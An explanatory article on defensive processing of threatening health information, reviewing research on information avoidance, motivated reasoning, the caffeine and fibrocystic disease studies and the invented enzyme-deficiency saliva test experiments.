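# Defensive processing of personally threatening health information

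## What defensive processing is and how it is detected

Defensive processing means handling threatening information in a way that makes the threat seem smaller, for example by ignoring, criticising or reinterpreting the information. Psychologists study it mostly in people who learn that a habit may harm them. Suppose a woman who drinks five cups of coffee a day reads an article reporting that caffeine causes a serious disease. She decides that the study was probably too small, that the disease is milder than the article suggests, and that five cups a day is not unusual. A friend who drinks only herbal tea, and so is less threatened by the finding, reads the same article and believes it.

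Defensive processing depends on personal relevance, meaning whether the health threat applies to the person who receives the information. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) pointed out that health campaigns are therefore often least persuasive to the people to whom they apply most. Defensive reactions can be quite obvious. Napper (2005), in *Self-Affirmation and the Processing of Health-Risk Information*, collected comments from female students who had just learned that their heavy drinking might raise their risk of breast cancer. One suspected the researchers of picking figures that suited them, another thought of breast cancer as something that happens to older people, and a third admitted to being sceptical and added that "maybe it's because I don't want to believe it".

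People who doubt threatening health information may be right. Some studies of caffeine are too small, and a coffee drinker may be the one who notices. Researchers therefore can't identify defensive processing from the doubt alone. They have to compare it with how the reader would have judged the same evidence with nothing at stake, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from constructing that comparison.

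### Where in the process it happens

Blumberg (2000), in *Guarding Against Threatening HIV Prevention Messages*, sorted defences by how far a person processes a message before stopping. People first notice a message, then take in its words, work out what the sentences mean, and finally connect the meaning with their own lives and judge whether it is true. Each step takes effort, and a person can stop after any of them.

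The earliest defence is to avoid the information, as when the coffee drinker sees the headline and turns the page. Psychologists define information avoidance as choosing not to learn available information, even when it is free or useful. The definition in *Developing a framework for understanding health information behavior change* also includes delay, such as when a patient keeps postponing a test. Blumberg considered wholesale avoidance a clumsy defence because it shuts out good news along with bad. It may still matter a good deal for health. *Colorectal cancer information avoidance is associated with screening adherence* (2024) reports a link between avoiding information about bowel cancer and screening behaviour, though this association does not establish which causes which.

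People can also start on a message but turn their attention away from the threatening parts, which Blumberg calls blunting. In one of his experiments, sexually active students watched a frightening film about HIV while a hidden camera recorded where they looked. Students who scored high on a blunting questionnaire remembered less of the AIDS information, but they did not look away from the screen noticeably more often. Presumably they were thinking about something else. On the internet, people can avoid threatening information by choosing what to click. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* describes an experiment in which participants received a fake diagnosis of intolerance to a food additive and then chose among search results. They picked more reassuring links and fewer alarming ones than people without the diagnosis.

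Suppression comes somewhat later in the sequence, when the reader understands every sentence but avoids the thought "this means me". Blumberg and his colleagues looked for it with a task in which people name the colour of a printed word and slow down if the word's meaning is already active in their minds. After the HIV film, the word "AIDS" slowed sexually active students more than students who had never had sex, and more than sexually active students who had seen no film. This fits suppression, because trying not to think about something tends to keep it active in the mind. The evidence is indirect, since worry alone might have the same effect.

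Criticising the evidence requires more engagement, because the coffee drinker has to read a study to find its flaws. Someone who is arguing back should therefore remember the message well, whereas someone who is blunting should remember it badly. Blumberg classes denial as a kind of motivated counterargument. People who accept the message remember it too, so a researcher who wants to show that someone argued back has to find the counterarguments as well as good memory for the message.

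A reader can also accept the link but downplay the seriousness of the disease. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, a 2002 article on health appeals, found that readers for whom the appeal was highly relevant judged the threat less severe. They also had less confidence in the protective action (response efficacy) and in their own ability to carry it out (self-efficacy).

Finally, a person can accept the whole claim and do nothing. One of Napper's students knew she should drink less but found that "easier said than done". Whether this is defensive is debatable. It is defensive if she makes the threat feel smaller by telling herself that she will cut down after graduating, but not if she is frightened and does not know how to refuse a drink among friends.

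People move between these defences, so blocking one can lead them to use another. Blumberg told some students before the HIV film that they would have to discuss it or take a memory test on it. Among these students, the memory gap between high and low blunters disappeared. But they produced more counterarguments, and neither their perceived risk nor their intention to use condoms changed overall. Epton and Harris (2016), in *Patterns of defensive responding to health risk information*, let 692 people in one study and 705 in another choose whether to read about health risks, and which ones. Those who chose a risk that did not apply to them were also more likely to go on to blunt and to counterargue. Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018), in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, surveyed people about Ebola and indoor tanning and found that the reactions tend to occur together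 in the same people, but that no single underlying "defensiveness" accounts for them. A study that measures only one reaction can therefore miss much of people's defensive processing.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

The standard explanation of why wanting something to be false can make it look false comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. For a decade, critics had argued that every supposed case of wishful thinking could be explained by what people already believed. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) replied that a wish affects the conclusion by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to the problem.

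Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer. Such people think harder and are misled by fewer mental shortcuts, for instance when they expect to have to justify their judgement to others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, such as "my coffee is harmless". Motivated reasoning, in the usual narrow sense, is reasoning shaped by a directional goal. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the two goals as separate, so a person can care a great deal about being right and also badly want one answer. Kunda suspected that this combination might make bias worse, since a person who thinks harder can build a better case for the answer she wants. At the time,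 nobody had tested this properly.

A directional goal starts a biased search of memory. Kunda and her colleagues led some students to believe that introversion is desirable and others that extraversion is. When asked for memories of their own behaviour, the first group recalled more introverted ones, and in a second study they recalled them faster. The search can extend to rules of inference. In one puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people also learn how common green cabs are. Most people ignore the frequency of green cabs, but participants asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer treated it as relevant. Kunda granted that these participants might just have been thinking harder, since the study could not show that they would have ignored the frequency if it had hurt their client.

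The most useful part of the theory is probably its claim that the search is constrained. People try to assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot, they give up the conclusion they wanted. In an experiment by William Klein and Kunda, students watched a man get a perfect score at history trivia. Some expected him to be their partner in a coming game and others their opponent. The future opponents rated his ability lower, on the grounds that luck matters a lot in trivia and the average student is pretty good at it. But even they rated him above average, because they could not explain away the perfect score.

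The constraint implies that the coffee drinker's doubts should depend on how many flaws she can find in the study. She can find plenty in a small study with a vague measure of caffeine intake, but fewer in a large and careful one, and then she may have to accept a conclusion she dislikes. She will not feel biased in either case, because each objection may be sensible on its own. She doesn't notice that she would not have looked for objections if the article had praised coffee.

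Kunda acknowledged that most of the evidence for the biased search was indirect. She also allowed that motivation might only determine which question a person asks. Someone who asks "is this study flawed?" will tend to find flaws because people ordinarily look for confirming instances, even without further influence from motivation. It is also unclear what the coffee drinker is protecting. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that it could be the pleasure of the next cup or her idea of herself as a coffee drinker, and say that more research is needed to establish whether motivated reasoning ever occurs without the self-concept playing a large part.

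### The two basic designs

Most experiments on defensive processing take one of two forms. In one, the relevance comparison, everyone reads the same message and the researcher compares people it applies to with people it does not. An early example is a 1965 study by Harold Kassarjian and Joel Cohen, who found that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers. The caffeine experiments use the same design.

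This design has the advantage of studying a real threat, since the smokers actually smoked. It can show that people at risk accept the message less, which is useful to know when writing health leaflets, but it cannot by itself show why, because researchers did not assign people to smoke. The smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before the report came out, and that belief may be part of why they smoked. Researchers can rule out some of the rival explanations by adding groups that share the habit but not the danger.

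In the other design, participants take a test for a condition that the researchers have invented, usually an enzyme deficiency, and the researchers choose at random who is told they have it. According to Napper, people with the bad result usually rate the test as less accurate and the condition as less serious. Because the groups are formed at random, they should be alike on average in habits, temperament and prior beliefs, so the different results must have caused the different judgements.

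Random assignment makes the people comparable before the news arrives, but it does not make the two pieces of news equally surprising, so a difference in how people respond does not show that a wish caused it. Students mostly expect to be healthy, as Kunda noted of these experiments, so an unfavorable result might look like a faulty test even to someone with no wishes in the matter. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes this point more generally about political experiments in which identical methods lead to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Switching the conclusion changes other things that affect reasoning besides the motive, so the design confounds their effects with the motive's.

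The trivia experiment avoids this problem because learning that a man will be your opponent changes what you want to be true about his knowledge of history without giving you any evidence about it. This is hard to replicate in medicine, where news that makes people want a particular conclusion is usually also information about their health.

### Belief, perceived risk, intention and behaviour

Researchers also have to decide what to measure, because a health message can fail in several ways. The coffee drinker may not believe that caffeine causes the disease. Agreeing with a message's conclusion is called message acceptance. She may accept the message but still rate her own risk as low. She may see the risk but have no intention of cutting down, or intend to cut down but soon return to five cups. Napper's thesis has separate measures for belief in the link between alcohol and breast cancer,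 the students' view of their own risk, their intentions and their later drinking.

A shift in one outcome measure is weak evidence of a shift in another. Low intention to change is an especially poor sign of defensiveness, since a person can fully believe a warning about coffee and still decide that drinking it is worth the risk. Some researchers therefore ask people directly about their defences. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* has one set of questions on the intention to change unhealthy habits and others on denial, suppression and reappraisal. Blumberg thought this kind of separation necessary because the common outcome measures may show that people defended themselves but rarely show how. Direct questions are also limited, because someone who has successfully avoided a thought may not be able to report it accurately.

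### The standard for unbiased updating

To call a reader biased is to imply that some other response would have been unbiased. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that fixes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In words: take the odds you gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and multiply them by how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. With $H$ for the claim that caffeine causes the disease and $E$ for the evidence in the article,

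$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the person's prior belief, or how likely they thought the claim was before seeing the new evidence. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the weight of the evidence. Two unbiased readers with different priors can give an article the same weight and still disagree, which is why prior beliefs are the standing objection to relevance comparisons.

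In these terms, motivated reasoning occurs when what people want to be true affects the likelihood ratio they assign to new evidence. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect their views of evidence, distinguishes this from a bias in which people weigh new evidence to fit what they already believe. The two can look identical on a familiar topic but are easier to distinguish on a new one, where people have almost no existing beliefs but may still have a preference. An invented enzyme deficiency is close to such a topic, although the students do have beliefs about their own health.

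The rule also implies that a good study should record people's beliefs as well as their ratings of the evidence, because a reader can criticize a study and still change her mind by the right amount. *Bayesian or biased?* measured people's beliefs about political questions before and after giving them new information, and compared the final beliefs with the Bayesian ones. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses a different consequence of the rule, that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. If it does, one piece of information may have changed how people wanted to read the next.

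Bayes' rule covers belief and perceived risk, but it does not settle whether to give up coffee, which also depends on how much the drinker enjoys it. Even for perceived risk, a researcher needs to know roughly what the actual risk is before calling a low estimate denial. Dillard and colleagues left denial out of their October 2014 Ebola survey because, according to public health sources, Americans who saw virtually no chance of catching Ebola were correct.

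## People at risk reading evidence about the risk

Some of the earliest experiments on resistance to health evidence involved smokers. In *An Experimental Study of Psychological Resistances to Fear Arousing Communications*, Janis and Terwilliger (1962) interviewed 31 adult smokers about their habits, then gave them either a mild or a frightening version of a message linking smoking to cancer. They concluded that a message that arouses strong fear motivates people to resist its arguments. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had found something similar in 1953. According to Napper, people who received the most alarming account of tooth decay were the least willing to change their behaviour.

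The 1962 experiment suggests that smokers resist a frightening message more than a mild one. Because everyone in it smoked, it can't show that smokers resist more than non-smokers would. Kassarjian and Cohen's 1965 study did compare smokers with non-smokers, but the two groups may have started out with different beliefs about smoking.

*Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* (1991) suggests that checking that both groups know the same facts isn't enough to solve this problem. Its 186 respondents included smokers, ex-smokers and non-smokers, who did not differ in their factual knowledge of the effects of smoking, but the smokers held different beliefs about them. They rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than the other groups rated theirs, but lower than the average Australian smoker's. Some smokers may also have talked themselves into these beliefs after they started smoking. In that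 case, the prior belief that a researcher wants to control for is partly a product of earlier defensive processing.

Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) explain in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* that later researchers turned to unfamiliar topics because people differed in what they already knew and believed. One such topic was a supposed link between caffeine and fibrocystic disease, in which women develop lumps or cysts in their breasts.

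### Kunda's caffeine experiments

In studies Kunda published in 1987, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine raises women's risk of fibrocystic disease and breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who were at almost no risk of either disease, caffeine consumption made no difference.

The men's responses help rule out one explanation based on prior beliefs. Heavy coffee drinkers might doubt any bad news about coffee, perhaps because they remember earlier scares that came to nothing. If so, the men who drank a lot of coffee should also have doubted the article, but they didn't.

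The women may still have known something the men did not. A woman who has drunk five cups a day for ten years and has healthy breasts has a small piece of evidence against the article, whereas a man with the same habit has none. In her next study, Kunda kept the claim about caffeine but made the disease sound trivial, describing it as so common that some doctors thought it shouldn't count as a disease. This time, women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article as convincing as women who consumed little. If the heavy consumers in the first study had doubted the article because of something they knew about caffeine, those in the second should have doubted it too, since the causal claim was the same.

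Together, the two comparisons make a fairly good case that the women's doubt depended on what they stood to lose, but the case has gaps. In her 1990 review, Kunda wrote only that men "may be presumed" to share women's beliefs about caffeine, which is weaker than measuring those beliefs. The mild version also changes more than the women's motive to doubt the evidence. A woman can't easily tell from experience whether she has escaped a condition so common and harmless, so her own good health is weaker evidence against the mild version than against the serious one.

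### Matching readers on what they already believed

In 1992 Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken controlled for prior beliefs more directly. They recruited women who drank coffee and women who did not, and matched the two groups on how strongly they already believed that caffeine causes fibrocystic disease. Each woman then read an article with evidence on both sides. Most of the evidence supported the link in the high-threat version and went against it in the low-threat version.

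The coffee drinkers ended up believing in the link less than the abstainers did, whichever version they had read. The researchers also asked the women what they thought of the parts of the article. According to Napper, the abstainers found about as many weaknesses in the evidence for the link as in the evidence against it, and thought the case for the link was better. The coffee drinkers found more weaknesses in the evidence for the link and did not think the case for it was better.

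Because the groups started with similar beliefs, it is harder to attribute the final gap to prior beliefs. But matching can itself produce a gap if coffee drinkers in general believe in the link less than abstainers do. In that case, a coffee drinker who scores as high as an abstainer has probably scored a little higher than she usually would. When she answers again, her score will tend to fall back towards the average for coffee drinkers, even if she has read nothing in the meantime. This drift could explain some of the gap that Liberman and Chaiken found. Kunda's comparison of serious and mild threats avoids this problem because she did not select her participants for having unusual beliefs, so the two studies are more convincing together than either is alone.

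The results also don't establish that the coffee drinkers judged the article less accurately than the abstainers did. People with nothing at stake may accept a scientific-looking warning without thinking hard about it. If so, the gap between the groups would come partly from the abstainers' credulity, and the coffee drinkers' extra criticism might be closer to what the article deserved.

### Inattention, shortcuts and biased scrutiny

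A coffee drinker could remain unconvinced by the article without having examined it. She might let her mind wander during the alarming paragraphs, or she might dismiss the article using a rule of thumb such as "scientists change their minds about coffee every year". The second response is heuristic processing in Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model of persuasion. People who process a message this way judge it by simple cues, for instance by trusting experts or assuming that a long message contains strong arguments.

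The model's other route is systematic processing, in which people examine the content itself. This takes more time and effort, and psychologists used to assume that people who did it were trying to get the right answer. Chaiken and her colleagues later added what they call defence motivation, the wish to hold beliefs that fit one's picture of oneself. Napper explains that this wish can affect both routes. A person can pick whichever rule of thumb gives the answer she wants, or she can engage in biased systematic processing, reading the article closely but applying stricter standards to the parts that threaten her.

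Liberman and Chaiken looked for signs that coffee drinkers had skipped the threatening parts of the article and found none. The drinkers had specific complaints about those parts. People who had just failed an intelligence test responded similarly in a 1983 experiment by Robert Wyer and Dieter Frey, which Kunda reviews. After reading a report on the strengths and weaknesses of such tests, they remembered more of the arguments in the tests' favour than people who had passed, but judged the tests less valid. Presumably they had spent time trying to refute those arguments, though nobody observed this.

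Shortcuts are harder to rule out. A reader who assumes that any evidence against coffee is probably flawed will also report more weaknesses in the threatening half of an article, even if she hasn't read it closely. To distinguish this shortcut from close reading, researchers have to check whether threatened readers still notice which evidence is good and which is bad.

In some research, having a personal stake made people better judges of arguments, which looks like the opposite of defensive processing. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for unwelcome policies, such as higher tuition fees. Students who expected the policy to affect them were more persuaded by strong arguments, and less persuaded by weak ones, than students who did not. Sherman and colleagues argue that people respond differently to health warnings because a warning can threaten their self-image as well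 as their interests.

Kunda thought that the students might have been biased too. The experiments compared students who cared about the policy with students who cared less, but hardly any in either group would have wanted to pay more. A student can recognise a strong argument for higher fees and still rate it lower than someone who wants fees to rise would. To test for this bias, researchers need people with opposite wishes to read the same argument, or the same people to read arguments for opposite conclusions.

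### How a biased reader can feel objective

If a threatened reader pays attention and recognises good evidence, it isn't obvious where the bias comes in. Thagard and Kunda (1987), in *Hot Cognition*, tried to work this out in enough detail to run on a computer. They extended an existing program called PI ("processes of induction"), which solves problems and forms general rules from examples. Their version, Motiv-PI, adds a simple representation of a person, with attributes such as drinking coffee and goals such as being healthy. One imaginary person, Sandra, drinks coffee and smokes. Each of her goals has a priority, which is how much it matters to her on reflection, and an activation, which is how much it matters to her at the moment. Her health goal has a high priority (0.9) but a rather low activation (0.4).

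When Sandra hears about coffee drinkers who developed fibrocystic disease, the program goes through the following steps:

1. The examples prompt it to consider the general rule that women who drink coffee get the disease.
2. It supposes that Sandra has the disease and works out what this would mean for her goals. She would no longer be healthy, so the rule is unwelcome. How unwelcome it is depends on the priority and the activation of the goals it affects.
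3. It searches for evidence that the rule doesn't apply to Sandra, for instance that she isn't really a coffee drinker.
4. If the rule does apply to her, it searches her memory for coffee drinkers who never got the disease. A counterexample is enough to block the rule.
5. It also raises the amount of evidence it requires before accepting the rule.
6. If the evidence is strong enough to pass even this higher threshold, the program accepts the rule. It then lowers the priority of the goal at stake, so that having the disease no longer seems so bad.

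The threshold in step 5 legitimately depends on how much things of a given kind usually vary. PI fairly readily concludes that all samples of a new metal burn with a green flame after a few examples, because samples of one metal tend to burn alike. It needs more examples to conclude that every bird of a new species is blue. Motiv-PI uses the same calculation but requires more examples when the conclusion is unwelcome and fewer when it is welcome.

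Sandra can do all this without believing anything she knows to be false. The healthy coffee drinkers she remembers are real people, and wanting a larger sample is often good practice. The bias comes from what starts and ends the search for evidence. When the program is set to reach a welcome conclusion, such as that Sandra is extraverted, it looks for evidence that she goes to parties or talks to strangers. It stops once it has found enough, so it never gets to the occasions when she was shy. A person who reasoned like this would see only the evidence her search had turned up, and would think that evidence had led her to her conclusion. The psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg call this an "illusion of objectivity".

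The model could also explain why the bias disappeared when Kunda made the disease sound trivial. The program searches harder the more an unwelcome conclusion matters to Sandra, so it would hardly search at all if the condition were harmless.

The working program shows that the account is coherent, but not that people reason this way. Thagard and Kunda conceded that they had no direct evidence that threatened readers apply stricter rules. In 1989, B. R. Sherman and Kunda looked for such evidence by having participants read a detailed description of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. The first result threatened heavy caffeine consumers and suited light consumers, while the second did the opposite.

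People were less persuaded by a result that threatened them, whichever result it was. Threatened readers listed fewer of the study's methodological strengths when asked, and rated its methods as less sound, including the sample size, the reliability of participants' self-reports, and even the prestige of the research institution. But they still distinguished the study's stronger features from its weaker ones, as the other readers did, although they gave the strong features less credit. A reader who had dismissed the whole study with a rule of thumb would have had no reason to make these distinctions, so this is better evidence for biased systematic processing than Liberman and Chaiken could offer.

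The experiment is less good at separating wishes from prior beliefs. Some people avoid coffee because they think it is bad for them, and they would be surprised to read that it slows a disease. It isn't clear how much this finding threatens them, since they could start drinking coffee. They may therefore doubt it more because it surprises them than because they wish it were false. Nobody observed the search for counterexamples in step 4 either, so the participants may have disliked the conclusion first and then rated everything connected with it lower.

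An older experiment on the death penalty gives some support to the idea that people accept unwelcome evidence when they can't find anything wrong with it. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. According to Kunda, participants who had read only one study and no criticisms of it moved towards its conclusion, whatever their initial view. The researchers then supplied criticisms and replies. Participants used these against the study they disagreed with, objecting for instance that its sample was too small, and the two sides ended further apart than they started. So the criticisms seem to have mattered a good deal, though participants didn't have to think of them themselves. The experiment also has the familiar problem that each side may simply have found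 one of the studies less plausible.

### A frightening film instead of an article

Morris and Swann (1996) found a different pattern in two studies in which college students watched one of two frightening HIV prevention films. Blumberg reports that afterwards the sexually active students saw themselves as less at risk of HIV, were less interested in further information about AIDS and were less keen to become peer educators. They also remembered less of what the film said about AIDS. Students who had never had sex showed none of these effects.

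The poorer memory sets this study apart from the caffeine studies and suggests that the sexually active students were blunting, at least for part of the film. Morris and Swann called the whole pattern denial, by which they meant avoiding anything threatening by keeping away from it or suppressing knowledge of it. Blumberg objected that AIDS educators can't use a definition this broad to predict the effects of their programmes. In his view, the results came from several defences at once. Students who argued against the film could have felt safer afterwards, those who were trying not to think about AIDS would not have wanted more information, and those who distracted themselves would have remembered less.

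The difference may also be due to the participants' task. In the caffeine experiments, people read an article and then gave their opinion of the evidence. Sherman and colleagues, for example, told the women in their experiment that the study was about students' opinions of scientific articles. Someone with that task has a reason to read the whole article, and criticising it is the obvious way to resist it. A film about AIDS is more upsetting and gives the viewer less to criticise, so thinking about something else may be easier. If so, the caffeine experiments probably underestimate how much people ignore threatening evidence in ordinary life, where nobody asks them to evaluate it.

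### Replications and the truth about caffeine

Other researchers have replicated the basic difference. Sherman and colleagues reused Liberman and Chaiken's high-threat article, and the coffee drinkers in their control group rejected it more than the abstainers did. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing* also reports that the readers most at risk were less persuaded by messages about caffeine and about olestra, a fat substitute used in snacks. These results are encouraging, but many of them come from a single claim about coffee, and two of the experiments used the same article, so something peculiar to that topic could account for part of the effect.

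*Health Locus of Control and Defensive Bias*, a thesis at Oklahoma State University, did not find the effect. College-aged participants read an article online about caffeine and fibrocystic disease, and those it threatened most were no more defensive than those it threatened least. The thesis also found no relation between defensiveness and health locus of control, meaning whether people think their health is up to them or to outside forces such as luck. People may read less carefully on the internet than in a laboratory, and a careless reader might not feel threatened. But the effect may also be weaker or less dependable than the early studies suggest.

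The women who doubted the caffeine articles were probably right. Some early studies linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease, but later, better-controlled studies mostly found no connection. Doctors now usually speak of fibrocystic changes rather than a disease, because the changes are very common and in most women do not raise the risk of cancer. A 2016 review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer found that coffee does not appear to cause breast cancer. Sherman and colleagues told their participants at the end of the experiment that the article was false.

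Kunda's mild version contained the same dubious claim about caffeine and described the condition roughly as doctors do today. The women who drank a lot of coffee found that version as convincing as everyone else did, so it does not follow that they were better judges of the evidence.

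## How people respond to an unwelcome medical test result

People's existing experience and opinions can affect how they respond to an article about caffeine. In the 1980s, the psychologists John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle avoided this problem by inventing a disease. They offered students a saliva test for "thioamine acetylase (TAA) deficiency", the supposed lack of a fictitious enzyme said to protect against pancreatic disorders.

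### The invented enzyme deficiency

A student arrives for what she thinks is a study of student health. She hears about the enzyme, rinses with mouthwash, and dips a paper strip into a sample of her saliva. In early versions, the strips reacted to sugar, so the researchers could turn one green by sweetening the mouthwash. After getting her result, the student rates how serious the deficiency is and how accurate she thinks the test is. The researchers then explain the deception.

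Because nobody has heard of TAA deficiency, nobody has read that it is harmless, knows someone who lived a long life with it, or has a habit linked to it that they want to defend. But a student who feels well still has some reason to doubt a bad result.

In their 1986 experiment, Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle told some students that they had the deficiency and others that they did not. Students told they had it rated the deficiency as less serious and the test as less accurate than the other students did. The researchers also led some students to believe that about one person in five had the deficiency, and others that four in five had it. Students who believed it was less common rated it as more serious.

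Someone with a bad result can also feel safer by supposing that many other people have the same condition. In a separate 1988 study, the same three researchers asked students and physicians how common various real disorders were. In both groups, people who had had a disorder thought it was more common than those who hadn't. They may have wanted to feel less alone, but people who have had an illness also tend to hear about other people's cases.

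The lower severity ratings also have a non-defensive explanation. A student who feels fine and learns that she has TAA deficiency has evidence that someone can have it without feeling ill, which a student with a good result lacks.

Ditto, Jemmott and John Darley repeated the experiment in 1988 and told some of the students that the deficiency was treatable. Students with the bad result again rated the condition as less serious and the test as less accurate, but this seems to have happened mainly among those who had not been told about a treatment. If so, the finding supports motivated reasoning, because a treatment makes bad news easier to bear but does not affect whether a strip of paper can detect an enzyme. A student who doubted the test only because she felt well should have doubted it just as much after hearing about the treatment.

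Other people's reactions also matter. In *Coping With Health Threat*, a 1991 experiment by Croyle and Hunt, every participant tested positive for an enzyme deficiency. Each was tested alongside another student who was secretly working for the researchers. When this student made light of the deficiency, participants became less concerned about their own result, although they had no reason to think the student knew anything about enzymes. What they intended to do about the deficiency depended on whether the other student had also tested positive, rather than on the remark, apparently because the other student's result changed how common they thought the deficiency was.

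Researchers have continued to use the invented deficiency for other purposes. *Endogenous testosterone levels are associated with assessments of unfavourable health information* describes a version in which all 52 participants, male students, got the bad result. They then rated how serious and how common TAA deficiency and 19 real conditions were. Researchers can compare the men with one another, but they can't tell how the bad news affected the ratings because nobody got good news.

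### Doubting a diagnosis while remembering its symptoms

In a 1988 experiment, Croyle and Gerald Sande told some students that a test for TAA deficiency was 95% accurate and others that it was 75% accurate. Despite being given these figures, students who tested positive rated the test as less accurate and the deficiency as less serious than students who tested negative did.

A positive result from a 95% accurate test leaves considerable doubt if the condition is rare, even though 95% sounds close to certain. Suppose one student in twenty has the deficiency and the test is right 95% of the time, whether or not a student has it. Out of 400 students, 20 have the deficiency and 19 of them test positive. Another 19 test positive by mistake, because the test is wrong for 5% of the 380 students without it. A student who tests positive therefore has only an even chance of having the deficiency. If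 the test were 75% accurate, the chance would be about 14%.

A student could therefore believe everything the researchers told her and still doubt that she was ill. But this reasoning takes the test's accuracy as given, so it doesn't explain why she would rate the test as less accurate. For that, she would also have to doubt the researchers' accuracy figure at least slightly, and a surprising result might well lead her to do so.

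Croyle and Sande also asked about symptoms and behaviour supposedly linked to the deficiency. Students who had tested positive remembered more of both. The deficiency could not have caused any symptoms, so these students must have remembered ordinary complaints that they would otherwise have forgotten or thought too minor to mention.

People who defensively doubt a diagnosis can still recall symptoms that support it, because the two questions they are asked direct their attention to different things. When they rate the test, they think about what could have gone wrong with it. When somebody asks whether they have had a particular symptom, they look for occasions when they had it, and most people can find a few.

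People do something similar when they have no stake in the diagnosis. *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* reports three experiments in which participants read about a character with mild symptoms of depression. If they also read that the character was genetically predisposed to depression, they were more likely to misremember the symptoms as severe ones they had read about elsewhere in the experiment. Practising clinicians with master's degrees made the same mistake. In an earlier experiment, closer to Croyle and Sande's, participants who had been led to believe they themselves were predisposed to depression reported more symptoms over the previous two weeks than participants who had not.

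Readers had no obvious reason to want a fictional character to be severely depressed, so a diagnosis can probably distort memory even when people have no wish to believe it. Croyle and Sande's symptom reports are therefore poor evidence of motivated reasoning, though they are still of practical interest. A patient may report more symptoms if her doctor asks about them after giving her the test result, so the additional symptoms are not independent confirmation of the test.

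### The strip that never changed colour

In all these experiments, people gave their opinions after receiving the news. In 1992, Ditto and David Lopez studied what people do while the news is still coming in by letting students run the saliva test themselves. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's account of the procedure. Each student put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

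All the students looked at the same strip of paper, which didn't change color. This was good news for those who thought green meant deficiency and bad news for those who thought it meant health. The strip may have been boring to watch or looked slightly green in some lights, but equally so for both groups.

The researchers asked the students to put the strip in an envelope as soon as they had their result, and timed how long this took. Students who got good news took about 75 seconds, while those who got bad news took about 105. Roughly half of the students with bad news tried to check the result, compared with fewer than one in five of those with good news. They dipped the strip again (one of them a dozen times), tried a new one, or put a strip directly on their tongues. Some shook the strip or blew on it.

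It is natural to read this as wishful thinking, but a student with no wishes at all might also wait longer for green to appear if she expected to be healthy. Suppose she thinks beforehand that she has a 10% chance of being deficient. She also thinks that a strip that is going to turn green will do so within 20 seconds four times out of five. If green means health and the strip hasn't changed after 20 seconds, her chance of being deficient is

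$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times 0.20}\approx 36\%.$$

She is still probably healthy, so it makes sense for her to go on watching. If green means deficiency, the same 20 seconds reduce her chance of being deficient to

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.20}{0.10\times 0.20+0.90}\approx 2\%,$$

and she might as well put the strip away. The waiting times therefore can't separate hope from expectation. The same goes for the extra dipping, since someone who is fairly sure that she is healthy may suspect that she did the test wrong. Ditto and colleagues in 2003, and Britta Renner in 2004, later varied people's expectations to deal with this problem.

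Ditto and Lopez also asked students about irregularities in their lives that might have affected the test, such as a change in diet or a bad night's sleep. Students with an unfavourable result listed more of them and rated the test as less accurate. Their lists may have been true, because hardly anyone has a completely regular week. But students with a good result had presumably had similar irregularities, and it didn't occur to them that these might make their result wrong.

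In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from pieces of information that they examined one at a time, stopping whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. The information was mostly damning. Gilbert describes how participants who disliked the student turned over a few cards and gave up, while those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something nice to say. Participants' confidence in their own health can't explain this difference, because the task didn't involve health. But they may have assumed that likeable people tend to be clever, in which case the bad information would have surprised them more when they liked the student.

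### Thinking more about bad news

Ditto's explanation, which he calls the quantity-of-processing view, is that people think more about information they don't want than about information they do. They accept good news after a quick look, but bad news makes them consider what else might explain it. Holtcamp (2012), in *Flavors of Uncertainty*, reports Ditto's example of a patient who will believe one doctor who says she is healthy but wants a second opinion if told she is dying.

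Seeking a second opinion on a terminal diagnosis is sensible, since a mistaken one could lead to useless treatment and a good deal of misery. A mistaken all-clear can be just as dangerous, but on Ditto's account, a patient whose test missed a tumour is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. He thinks people get into trouble more by failing to think about good news than by refusing to think about bad news.

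According to Kunda, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski had proposed that people go through essentially the same sequence of reasoning whatever they want to believe, and that their goals determine when it "freezes", or stops. On this view, students who got good news from the saliva test would have thought of the same objections as those who got bad news if they had kept reasoning. Kunda agreed that a wish could make reasoning longer or shorter, but thought it could also lead people to consider different beliefs and rules from the start. On her account, a student with bad news might immediately blame the result on a bad night's sleep and never think of the reasons for trusting the test.

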